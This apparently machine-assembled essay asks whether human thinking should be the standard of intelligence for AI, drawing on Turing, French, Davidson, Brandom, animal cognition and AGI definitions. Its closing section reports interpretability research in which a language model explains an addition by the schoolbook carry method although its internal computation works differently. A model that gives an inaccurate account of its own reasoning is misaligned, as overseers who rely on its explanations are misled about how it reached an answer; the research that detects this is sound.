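# Is Human Thinking the Standard of Intelligence for Advanced AI?

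## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, and researchers have mostly judged these machines by comparing them with people. Some philosophers and scientists believe a system is intelligent only if it thinks as people do, however well it performs. Others regard human thinking as one of many possible kinds and use it as a reference only because it is familiar. The disagreement has grown sharper as machines have begun to produce good results in ways that people find hard to follow.

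Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one such result. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a better design for LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves (ripples in space-time) with laser beams running down four-kilometre arms. His team gave a design program the available parts, such as lenses, mirrors and lasers, and let it combine them almost without limit. The first designs looked to Adhikari like "alien things or AI things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. Even after the team cleaned them up, he would have called the chosen design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The physicists needed months to understand how it worked. The design adds a three-kilometre ring in which the light circulates before reaching the detector. It probably uses a method of reducing quantum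 noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari said that if LIGO's builders had known of it, the observatory would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive all along.

People who agree on every fact about the program may still disagree about whether that was intelligence, because they use different standards. Thousands of people had thought about LIGO for forty years and missed the idea, and an engineer who had found it would have earned a reputation for brilliance. But the program belongs to a family of software that the physicist Mario Krenn first created to design optical experiments, and such software can work very differently from the way a physicist thinks. A later program from Krenn's group starts from a very general diagram of possible experiments, calculates how far the output is from the one the researchers want, and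 adjusts the diagram until the difference is zero. It cannot explain why the result is interesting, and it is useful only for optics. Someone who calls this intelligence is judging the result, while someone who doesn't is judging how the program reached it or how little else it can do.

### Three claims about human thinking

People who say that human thinking is the standard of intelligence may mean any of three things. The *only-kind claim* is that nothing is intelligent unless it thinks in a human-like way. The *highest-kind claim* is that other intelligences may exist but none can surpass human thinking in kind, so a machine might be faster than a person, or remember more, without being a better kind of thinker. The *yardstick claim* is that human ability is the right reference for judging AI, whatever intelligence is in itself. Under the only-kind claim, the LIGO program is not intelligent.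 Under the highest-kind claim, it may be intelligent, but it can't be a better kind of thinker than a person. Under the yardstick claim, we should judge it by comparing its design with what physicists had managed.

One can hold any of these claims without the other two. For example, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, define "True Intelligence" by a system's internal organisation. They derive five architectural conditions from the study of human cognition, including a bodily fusion of the senses and a layer that coordinates specialised parts, and they argue that benchmark scores cannot establish general intelligence. They call their definition a stipulation, so they lean towards the only-kind claim without quite asserting it. A reader who did assert it on their grounds would reject the yardstick claim, because Subasioglu and Subasioglu oppose scoring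 machines against human populations. The same reader could also expect a machine with the right architecture to outthink everyone alive, and so reject the highest-kind claim.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make something close to the highest-kind claim in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They hold that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, that talk of AI surpassing it is "more hype than insight", and that comparing the two as competitors on the same terms is a category error. That rules out the yardstick claim. It does not commit them to the only-kind claim, because they deny AI only "intelligence in the human sense", which leaves room for another sense. But ranking human intelligence above AI is in tension with saying the two cannot be compared, since things that cannot be compared cannot be ranked. Someone who wants to keep the ranking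 has to name the respect in which human thinking is higher (shared moral reasoning, perhaps) and accept comparison on that.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) accept the yardstick claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They conclude that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text, already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they weigh the kinds of evidence people use to judge one another's intelligence: basic literacy and conversation, then olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries. The best models pass the first two tiers. Yet Chen and his co-authors deny that intelligence must follow the human model, and they call their top tier "superhuman", so they accept neither of the other claims. Marcus, in *Rumors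 of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. His objection challenges the quality of their evidence but does not settle whether people are the right standard.

### Process and performance

"Human-like" has two meanings, and the difference matters for all three claims. A system is human-like in process if it reaches its answers the way a person does, and human-like in performance if it succeeds where people succeed and fails where they fail. A system can be human-like in one sense without being human-like in the other.

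Work by Krenn's group gives an example of software matching human performance through a different process. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger's team proposed an experiment to entangle two particles of light that have never interacted, so that they share a single quantum state. Krenn's student Soren Arlt set the software the same task, and it produced a layout so unlike Zeilinger's that Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University confirmed that the experiment worked. The new design was also simpler than Zeilinger's.

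AI and human performance can also differ. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a man's eye from a woman's above chance from a photograph of the retina, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, but neural networks can. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 175,825 photographs in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the model's accuracy as 86.5 per cent, falling to 78.6 per cent on photographs from an outside source. People can partly explain how the networks do this. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an earlier score of 77.9 per cent in young adults, on a measure where chance is 50, using only features that people can define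 and measure, such as the angle of the blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc. Korot's model scores 93 on the same measure. The two scores come from different groups of people, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of how much people have yet to explain.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw a related distinction between *human-like* intelligence, which works by comparable processes, and *human-level* intelligence, which matches human performance by any means. Two systems at the same level overall can still make quite different mistakes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term *strange intelligence* for a mix of abilities and failures that does not follow the familiar human pattern. The popular word "alien" can refer to several different properties, including where a system came from and what it can do (*Xeno-Interpretability*,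 2026). The only-kind claim is usually about process, so testing it requires some knowledge of what goes on inside a system, while performance tests are enough for the yardstick claim.

### Consciousness and moral status

Some people refuse to call a machine intelligent because they think it feels nothing. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that coupling intelligence with consciousness creates a sharp boundary between sentient beings and systems that operate "mechanistically without experience". But intelligence and consciousness are different properties. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that general intelligence might be understood as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. Consciousness here means having experiences at all. Perhaps nothing can have that ability without having experiences, but this would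 be a discovery about the world, and defining "intelligence" to include experience would not establish it.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue, against their own side, that a perfect imitator's possible lack of an inner life counts against its intelligence only if intelligence requires an inner life. They do not rely on that assumption. The book *AI and Consciousness* opens with a section headed "Experts Do Not Know and You Do Not Know", and anyone who made consciousness part of the definition of intelligence would have to suspend judgement about the intelligence of every machine until the experts did know.

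Moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, is also different from intelligence. A newborn baby has moral status but can solve almost no problems. Moral status also doesn't obviously depend on resembling people. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel imagines AI persons who can divide and merge at will and might still deserve rights equal to ours. The question about the human standard concerns intelligence, so one can answer it either way without deciding what machines feel or what people owe them.

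### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. It means AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks, usually about as well as people, unlike narrow systems such as chess programs. *Human-level AI* is AI that does as well as people, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, objects that humans are not general intelligences, so a machine could equal them and still fall short of AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in practically all domains. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of a machine that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any man, "however clever".

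The usual definitions all refer to people, but not to the same people. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and measures them with tests that psychologists wrote for humans, on the ground that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues define AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people can do more with better tools. Without it, one could say that humans match any superintelligence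 simply by first building one.

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about which humans to compare systems with and how much a weakness should count. Chen and his co-authors compare models with individual humans, excuse the models' errors because humans make errors too, and conclude that AGI is here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the standard of the well-educated adult, because that standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities and the systems had critical deficits, including in long-term memory. DeepMind's published levels of AGI use percentiles of human performance, and Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that they put current systems at "emerging" and not yet at "competent". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues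 (2025) decline to define the term because they think the disagreement reflects conflicting values. One definition refers to neither people nor ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than a hundred billion dollars in profit.

### Current systems and two practical questions

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems do mathematics at the frontier of research. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Computers have checked the proof, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it almost unreadable by humans. Genewein and colleagues list achievements outside mathematics, including moving a 500,000-line program from one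 programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet the same class of system still fails at some tasks most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but their scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent when a model had to be right on every attempt at every variant of a task. Of all the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception. The testers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures would overstate the error rate in ordinary use. Researchers call this combination of advanced ability and basic mistakes "jagged intelligence", as Bhatia (2026) reports in *How a Simple Puzzle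 Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*.

One practical question is whether people should defer to such systems. Krenn thought a correct design was wrong, and he could discover his mistake only because a separate analysis was possible. Without such a check, people have to decide how much weight to give the system's answer against their own judgement. Someone who accepts the only-kind claim may reply that the system has no judgement to defer to and is only an instrument to rely on, like a thermometer. It is not obvious how much that changes, since people trust thermometers over their own sense of temperature.

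The other question is how to treat reasoning that differs from ours. Adhikari's team spent months turning a strange design into physics they could use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responds to OpenAI's release of 372 mathematics papers. He wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could do many other things with them. The alternative he names is to hand over the understanding to machines as well. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must give humans insight. They think mathematicians should hold out for reasoning that people can follow, and that a result without it is not yet mathematics. Physicists might accept a detector that works even if they can't follow the reasoning behind its design.

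## Whether only human-like thinking counts as intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence measures how well a machine can pass for a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought the question was too vague to answer as it stood, and that settling it by how people ordinarily use the word "think" would make the answer a matter for an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler version that people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Typing hides the players' looks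 and voices, because Turing wanted to judge only intellectual abilities. He saw no more reason to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

Turing saw a problem with his imitation game. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might do "something which ought to be described as thinking" and fail because it was very different from what a person does. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is too small by 100, whereas a machine that added instantly and correctly would lose. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if some machine did manage to play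 the game well. On that reply, passing is a sign of thinking, but failing doesn't show that a machine can't think, so the test doesn't support the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) accepted that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent. But he argued that nothing could pass unless it had lived as people live, so the test could certify only "culturally-oriented human intelligence". He proposed that the interrogator ask the human and the machine to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the made-up word "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find it rather sweet for a bear but hopeless for a star. French explained that it evokes "cuddly", "ugly" and the Ugly Duckling, associations that people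 collect over a lifetime without noticing. The interrogator polls a group of people beforehand and picks as human the player whose ratings are closer to the group's average. French also imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways would mean something different to it, and enough questions would expose it, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes affects intelligence.

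French made the same point with a story about flight. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers try to define flying but fail, because pebbles also move through the air, balloons stay up and penguins have wings. They settle for a Seagull Test, which certifies that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Pebbles and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers can say that failing proves nothing, but then they learn nothing about most things that fly.

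French was too pessimistic about what machines could imitate. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine to count how often names beginning with "Flu" appeared near the words "actress", "accountant" and "bear" on about 350 million web pages. He converted the counts into marks out of ten using a rule fixed in advance. As a name, "Flugly" scored 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comic film and 10 for a teddy bear. The method was crude, since the two low marks were based on one page and four pages respectively, but the marks came out in the order French expected. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) questions whether a program that depends on so much human writing counts as disembodied. That seems fair, because the people who wrote the pages had bodies, although the program itself did not.

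Modern chatbots can pass the Turing test with ordinary interrogators. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, people who played the three-party game judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when researchers had told it to adopt a persona. Its performance dropped sharply without that instruction. The model's knowledge and abilities were the same either way, so the interrogators were responding in large part to presentation. French's prediction about machines has fared badly, at least where interrogators don't use his polls, but he was right that the test is about seeming human.

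The comparison with flight has limits. We can say that a jet flies because we know what flying is without mentioning seagulls, but there is no agreed theory of intelligence that would let us judge machines in the same way. French thought that philosophers of AI needed such a theory more than they needed a test. Some words also require a particular way of doing a thing, as "handwriting" excludes a typed letter, however legible it is. Anyone who claims that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence has to give some reason to think that intelligence is more like handwriting than like flight, and philosophers have offered at least three.

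### Life and ends of one's own

One reason starts from the difference between living things and tools. The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris (2024), in *Intelligence as a human life form*, argues that AI is a tool with a long ancestry, going back to writing, and that it has no intelligence of its own. His argument has four steps:

1. A living thing has ends of its own, since it lives for no purpose beyond living. A tool has only the purposes of the people who make it or use it.
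2. Needs, fears, hopes and intentions arise only in a body that is born and will die.
3. Intelligence in the literal sense belongs to a life of this kind, and we take our standard for it from human life.
4. An AI system is not alive, so it has intelligence only in the sense in which a table has legs.

Ferraris considers the reply that people also serve outside purposes, such as passing on their genes or meeting their society's demands. He accepts this, but thinks people also have an internal purpose that always prevails, whereas a machine does nothing until someone starts it and then serves only human needs. If a machine appeared to have a purpose of its own, he would call that purpose a simulation that began with human agency.

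Ferraris's argument is weakest where it links having ends to being intelligent. If an accountant finds a clever way to reduce a client's tax bill, the solution is no less clever if she doesn't care at all about the client. Ferraris could answer that she took the job because she has a life and ends of her own, but these explain why she works on the problem, not how well she reasons about it. He also allows that artificial intelligence could be "infinitely more skilled" than natural intelligence. Given that, it is hard to see what he means by denying that the machine is intelligent, except that it lacks feelings and interests. Those matter a great deal, but they are distinct from the ability to solve problems.

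One objection to the idea that a machine's purposes are only simulated is that a purpose can come from someone else's plans and still belong to the creature that has it. Shepherds bred border collies to herd for the shepherds' benefit, yet the urge to herd is now the dog's own. Ferraris would presumably reply that the dog also gets hungry and will die, but that assumes that only living things can be intelligent, which was the thing to be proved. A simulation can also be the real thing. Simulating addition produces an actual sum, although simulating a storm makes nothing wet. Long Now's *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness* opposes critics who say that an AI model can never be more than a simulacrum of an intelligent entity, whatever it does. Those critics need to show that reasoning is like the storm. Turing gave a reason to doubt that the material matters. People thought it significant that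 computers and nerves both use electricity, but Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century, was to be entirely mechanical and could in principle have done the same computations. Turing wrote that we should look for "mathematical analogies of function" if we want to find likenesses between brains and machines.

Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that human-like thinking is the only kind of intelligence. Foxes and beavers have ends of their own, and so would a creature from another planet whose thinking was nothing like ours. Ferraris himself finds embodied intelligence in all living beings. He ties the word "intelligence" to human life in particular because he thinks broader definitions are too vague. If acting in an environment on the basis of information is enough, he argues, then opening a box is intelligent, though a complete idiot could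 do it. But a broad definition can allow for degrees. Opening a box may take a little intelligence, and designing one with a combination lock rather more.

### Giving and asking for reasons

A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever someone holds up something red, and may do so as reliably as a person. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, held that the parrot still does not judge that anything is red. Someone who makes that judgement commits herself to accepting that the thing is coloured and denying that it is green all over. Other people can ask for her reasons and object if she later says something incompatible. Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, speakers keep track of what they and others are committed to and entitled to say, and a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it and what would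 count as a reason for it.

A defender of the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence can argue that thinking requires thoughts with content, meaning thoughts that can be right or wrong about something. Thoughts get their content from the inferences that connect them. Those connections are rules, and rules exist only where a community holds its members to them. The only known community of this kind is the human one. The defender concludes that nothing thinks unless it does so as a participant in a practice like ours.

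In an essay for e-flux, Reza Negarestani, a philosopher who works in this tradition, accepts much of the argument but reaches a very different conclusion. He holds that conceptual thinking goes together with skill in using a public language, and that our private thoughts take their structure from public speech. But he argues that if thinking consists in performing certain functions, any suitable mechanism could perform them. He regards biology as the way thought happened to arise on Earth and calls it dogmatic to treat that history as part of thought's nature. He also rejects the imitation game as a test of general intelligence, and proposes testing whether an intelligence can conceive of bringing about something better than itself and then strive to do it.

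Negarestani is right about what the argument implies. Of its four premises, only the last mentions human beings, and it is only a record of who has been found to meet the standard so far. Similarly, all known life is on Earth, but biologists don't include "on Earth" in the definition of life. If machines asked one another for reasons and corrected one another's mistakes, they would satisfy the other premises whether or not their thinking resembled ours. In practice, the only partners now available to a newcomer are people, who speak human languages and already have views about what counts as a good reason. That affects how a machine could join in, but it doesn't require the machine to be human or to think by human processes.

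Chatbots give reasons when people ask for them, and the reasons are often good. It is less clear that they commit themselves to anything, since a chatbot may assert a claim in one conversation and deny it in the next, and nobody can hold it to either. On Brandom's account, this lack of continuity and accountability might be a serious failing, but a person who contradicted herself daily would share it, and future systems could perhaps overcome it.

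A more basic objection is that the argument concerns only one kind of intelligence. The design program that found the improvement to LIGO makes no claims and gives no reasons, yet it solved a problem that physicists had failed to solve. Babies also work things out before they can talk. Brandom calls the ability that sets language users apart "sapience", and he does not deny that creatures without it can be aware of their surroundings and respond to them skilfully. One can accept his whole account of sapience and still call some of that skill intelligent.

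### Whether a wholly alien thinker makes sense

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, gave an argument that seems to reach further, because it is meant to apply to any thinker at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) he was attacking the notion that different peoples or periods might have ways of thinking so different that neither side could translate the other. Applied to alien minds, his reasoning goes like this:

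1. We have reason to credit a creature with thoughts only if we can interpret it, which means working out what it believes and what its words or actions mean.
2. We can't work out its meanings without assuming something about its beliefs, or the other way round. So we have to begin by assuming that it is right, by our own lights, about most plain matters.
3. If every attempt at interpretation fails, we have no reason to call what it produces a language.
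4. We have no idea of truth that would let us make sense of true statements in a language that nobody could translate into ours.
5. So the idea of a thinker whose thoughts are wholly alien to us makes no sense.

Davidson illustrated the second step with a sailing boat. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch go by and calls it a yawl, you will probably decide that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You work out what he means by assuming that he sees roughly what you see, and without that assumption he might mean anything.

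The fourth step rests on work by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to yield a statement for each of its sentences, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The part after "if and only if" translates the quoted sentence into the language of the person giving the definition. Davidson thought that this requirement captures our best understanding of truth. If he was right, the word "true" loses its meaning when applied to sentences that nobody could ever translate.

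Even if the argument succeeds, it requires only that a thinker broadly agree with us about ordinary things, for instance that snow is white and that the boat has two masts. A machine could do so and have reached its beliefs by a process quite unlike ours. It could also make mistakes that no person would make, provided there were not so many that we could no longer interpret it. So a thinker could meet Davidson's requirement without being human-like in either process or performance. Davidson didn't even conclude that all thinkers share one conceptual scheme, because he thought that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same.

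Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, described a case that poses some difficulty for the argument. In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was criticising philosophers who took logic to describe how human minds work, and who would therefore have to say that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege said that we would have discovered a hitherto unknown kind of madness. He thought the laws of logic concern what follows from what, whoever is thinking, so it makes sense to ask which side is right. His standard is truth, and human reasoning has to meet it too. His view therefore doesn't support the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence, although he would have rejected an alien logic that failed to meet that standard.

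If a translator met Frege's beings, whose logic conflicts with ours, she might find that they constantly seemed to assert and deny the same thing at once. Before deciding they were mad, she would wonder whether she had mistranslated their word for "not". The better they were at building bridges and finding food, the more she would suspect a mistranslation, because a planner has to rule out some options in order to act on others. Davidson therefore seems right that a total conflict with our logic would look like a bad translation, or like no language at all. Smaller conflicts can still be intelligible. Intuitionist mathematicians, for example, refuse to assume that every statement is either true or false, and their colleagues understand them. Frege's beings make sense as long as they disagree with us in some places and agree in many others.

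In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson had made the world depend too much on what we can grasp. He asked readers to imagine a species whose members never develop beyond the mental age of a human nine-year-old. We can translate their language into part of ours, but they can never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Suppose one of them wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. A follower of Davidson among them might reply that the idea has no content, but we know that it makes sense and that there are such truths. Nagel saw no reason to think that our own position is different, since there could be beings who understand truths we never could, just as we understand truths that this species cannot.

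A follower of Davidson can accept much of this. The children share many beliefs with us, about food, weather and one another, and Nagel's higher beings might too. His example shows that a thinker may have some concepts that we could never acquire, but not that a thinker could have nothing in common with us. Someone might argue for the stronger claim by imagining a chain of species in which each can translate its neighbours but the two ends share almost nothing. Davidson considered a chain in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian.

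His question is a good one, but it shows only that we might be unable to recognise the Plutonians as thinkers, and leaves open whether they are. The first three steps of his argument concern the evidence we would need. Only the fourth moves from a lack of evidence to the conclusion that they can't be thinkers, by claiming that we have no idea of truth apart from translation into our own language. Nagel's example of the children is a strong reason to doubt this claim. Their philosopher correctly thinks that there are truths beyond him, although he couldn't state any of them. If he can do that, we can make sense of thoughts that we could never translate. So if we can't understand an alien at all, we should say that we can't tell whether it thinks.

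Part of Davidson's view still holds. To recognise intelligence in something, we need a point of contact with it, such as a problem we can see it solving. Current AI systems provide many. Chatbots learned from human text and reply in human languages, and physicists specified what they wanted from the LIGO program and could calculate whether its design would achieve it.

### Competence and mechanism

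In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two biases. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is denying that a language model is genuinely competent, even when it solves the problem, because its strategy differs from the human one. *Auxiliary oversight* is taking a poor result as proof that the model lacks an ability when something incidental prevented the model from showing it. Similarly, a pupil who understands geometry may fail a geometry exam in a language she reads badly. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against the opposite error of attributing human abilities to a machine because it sounds human.

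The mechanism can matter. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. It would do well in Turing's game, yet almost nobody wants to call it intelligent. The machine works nothing out, and once a conversation runs past the stored length, it has no line to look up. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam has the same fault, and she is human. The example is therefore a reason to ask whether a process can deal with cases that nobody prepared it for. It gives us no reason to ask whether people use the same process, although those who hold that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence may cite it as proof that the inner process decides the matter.

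Some people add by recalling number facts and carrying digits, while others, after long training, picture an abacus and move imaginary beads. An electronic circuit does neither. All three methods give the right sum for numbers the person or circuit has not added before, and it would be strange to say that only one of them is really addition. Because people do not all think in the same way, it is also unclear which process a defender of the human standard has in mind.

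Millière and Rathkopf propose using repeated experiments to find out which capacities and mechanisms a model uses for a task. Whether a given model's methods are broad or brittle is then a question for research. Someone who holds that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence might reply that he isn't making an error about competence, because he uses "intelligent" to mean "competent in the human way". He can define the word that way, but then we would learn nothing about what a system can do by learning that it is not intelligent, and what a system can do is usually what people want to know when they ask about its intelligence.

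### Animals

Animals are better counterexamples than chatbots to the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence, because chatbots learned from people, and a critic can always say that the intelligence in their answers belongs to the people who wrote the text. The survey *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reports that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects. Chimpanzees make a tool for catching ants or termites and improve it in stages, sometimes before they have used it, which suggests that they have some idea of the form they need. The crow family seems to be about as good at solving problems as chimpanzees are. *What is intelligent life?* (Desmond and Haslam) describes animals less closely related to us, including *Portia* jumping spiders, which plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey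 is out of sight, and cuttlefish, which rely on neurons in their arms to solve complex problems.

Pothos and Widdows conclude that, except for complex language, human intelligence does not differ in kind from that of many other animals. Some of their evidence is open to dispute. Researchers disagree about whether dogs and apes understand that others have beliefs, and no other animal does anything like science. As far as anyone can tell, other animals develop their tools only by gradual trial and error. Complex language is also a large exception, since Pothos and Widdows themselves credit written language with making human civilisation possible. But even one clever crow is enough to cast doubt on the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence, because that claim is not about which animals are the most intelligent.

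A defender could reply that the crow is intelligent because it resembles us in making tools. But if "human-like" covers both a crow and a spider, it seems to mean little more than being able to solve problems flexibly, and a machine might well do that. If it means something narrower, such as having a brain organised like ours or reasoning in words, it excludes the crow, and few people who have watched one bend a wire will accept that. French thought it plain that intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders through sparrows and dogs to eight-year-old children and adults, and he criticised the Turing test for being unable to detect any level below that of an adult human.

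Davidson was willing to accept the narrower meaning. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he discussed a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up the wrong tree. We would naturally say the dog believes that the cat went up that oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson saw no way to answer, because a belief about trees depends on many other beliefs about trees, and we have no grounds for attributing those to a creature without language. He also argued that having beliefs requires understanding that they can be mistaken, which he thought only language could supply. He may be right that the dog has no belief with exactly the content of an English sentence. But the dog can still learn from its mistake and look elsewhere next time, which takes some intelligence however we describe the state that guided it.

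Research on animals also shows how easily a human standard can distort the evidence. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* notes that researchers have compared animals with human infants and set them tasks that suit human strengths. An animal with no hands may fail such a task for the same sort of reason that the pupil failed her geometry exam. A human standard can also lead people to credit animals with too much. Desmond and Haslam warn that if a sea otter uses tools, people tend to assume that it can also count or plan ahead, because those abilities develop together in children, but they may not in other species. This is a reason not to infer one ability from another just because the two go together in humans, whether the subject is an otter or a chatbot.

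Desmond and Haslam draw a more radical conclusion, that intelligence is a label people attach to a varied set of traits that helped our ancestors survive, and that we apply it when a creature surprises us. We find it clever when some California ground squirrels chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent, but not when a squirrel freezes in front of a car, although freezing is also an old and usually effective defence against predators. They think the difference lies in our expectations, and that "intelligence" mostly means being like us.

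If so, the claim that only human-like thinking counts as intelligence would be true, but only as a claim about the word "intelligence". Even that conclusion is doubtful. People invented the idea of weight because they had things to carry, but stones already had weight. We can also explain what the squirrel on the road lacks without appealing to surprise. It responds in the same way to a hawk and a lorry, and it cannot adjust when its response stops working. If rubbing on snakeskin turned out to be equally rigid, we could stop calling it intelligent for the same reason. Similarly, Pothos and Widdows do not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over more than a hundred kilometres, since almost every pigeon inherits that skill. The *Portia* spider's detours are harder to dismiss, because the spider has to fit each route to its surroundings. Desmond and Haslam accept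 that discovering this ability did not change what the spiders had been doing.

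## How far the reasoning of AI systems differs from human reasoning

Language models learn from text that people wrote, but their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next word, by whatever method works. A model could therefore give human-sounding answers by methods that no person uses. To find out whether it does, researchers have to examine its internal computations, and some of their clearest results concern arithmetic.

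### How a language model adds 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, a child at school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does the same sum. Each artificial neuron usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so examining neurons one by one explains little. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", which often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced how these features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

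The model turned out to work along separate paths at the same time:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. Another path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5", as if the model were looking up an entry in a memorised table.
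3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

On this account, the model never carries a 1. It needs both paths, because one gives only a rough estimate and the other gives only the final digit, 5, which many numbers share.

The imitation network is only an approximation, so Anthropic's researchers also tested the account on the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as expected if it had kept the estimate of the size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it output 91 rather than the expected 92. They concluded that the two paths are real and largely separate, but warned against reading too much into the exact numbers.

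When asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced that conversation too and found that the same features as before had produced the answer. Nothing in the training forced the model's explanation to match its method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations people write, and to do sums through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

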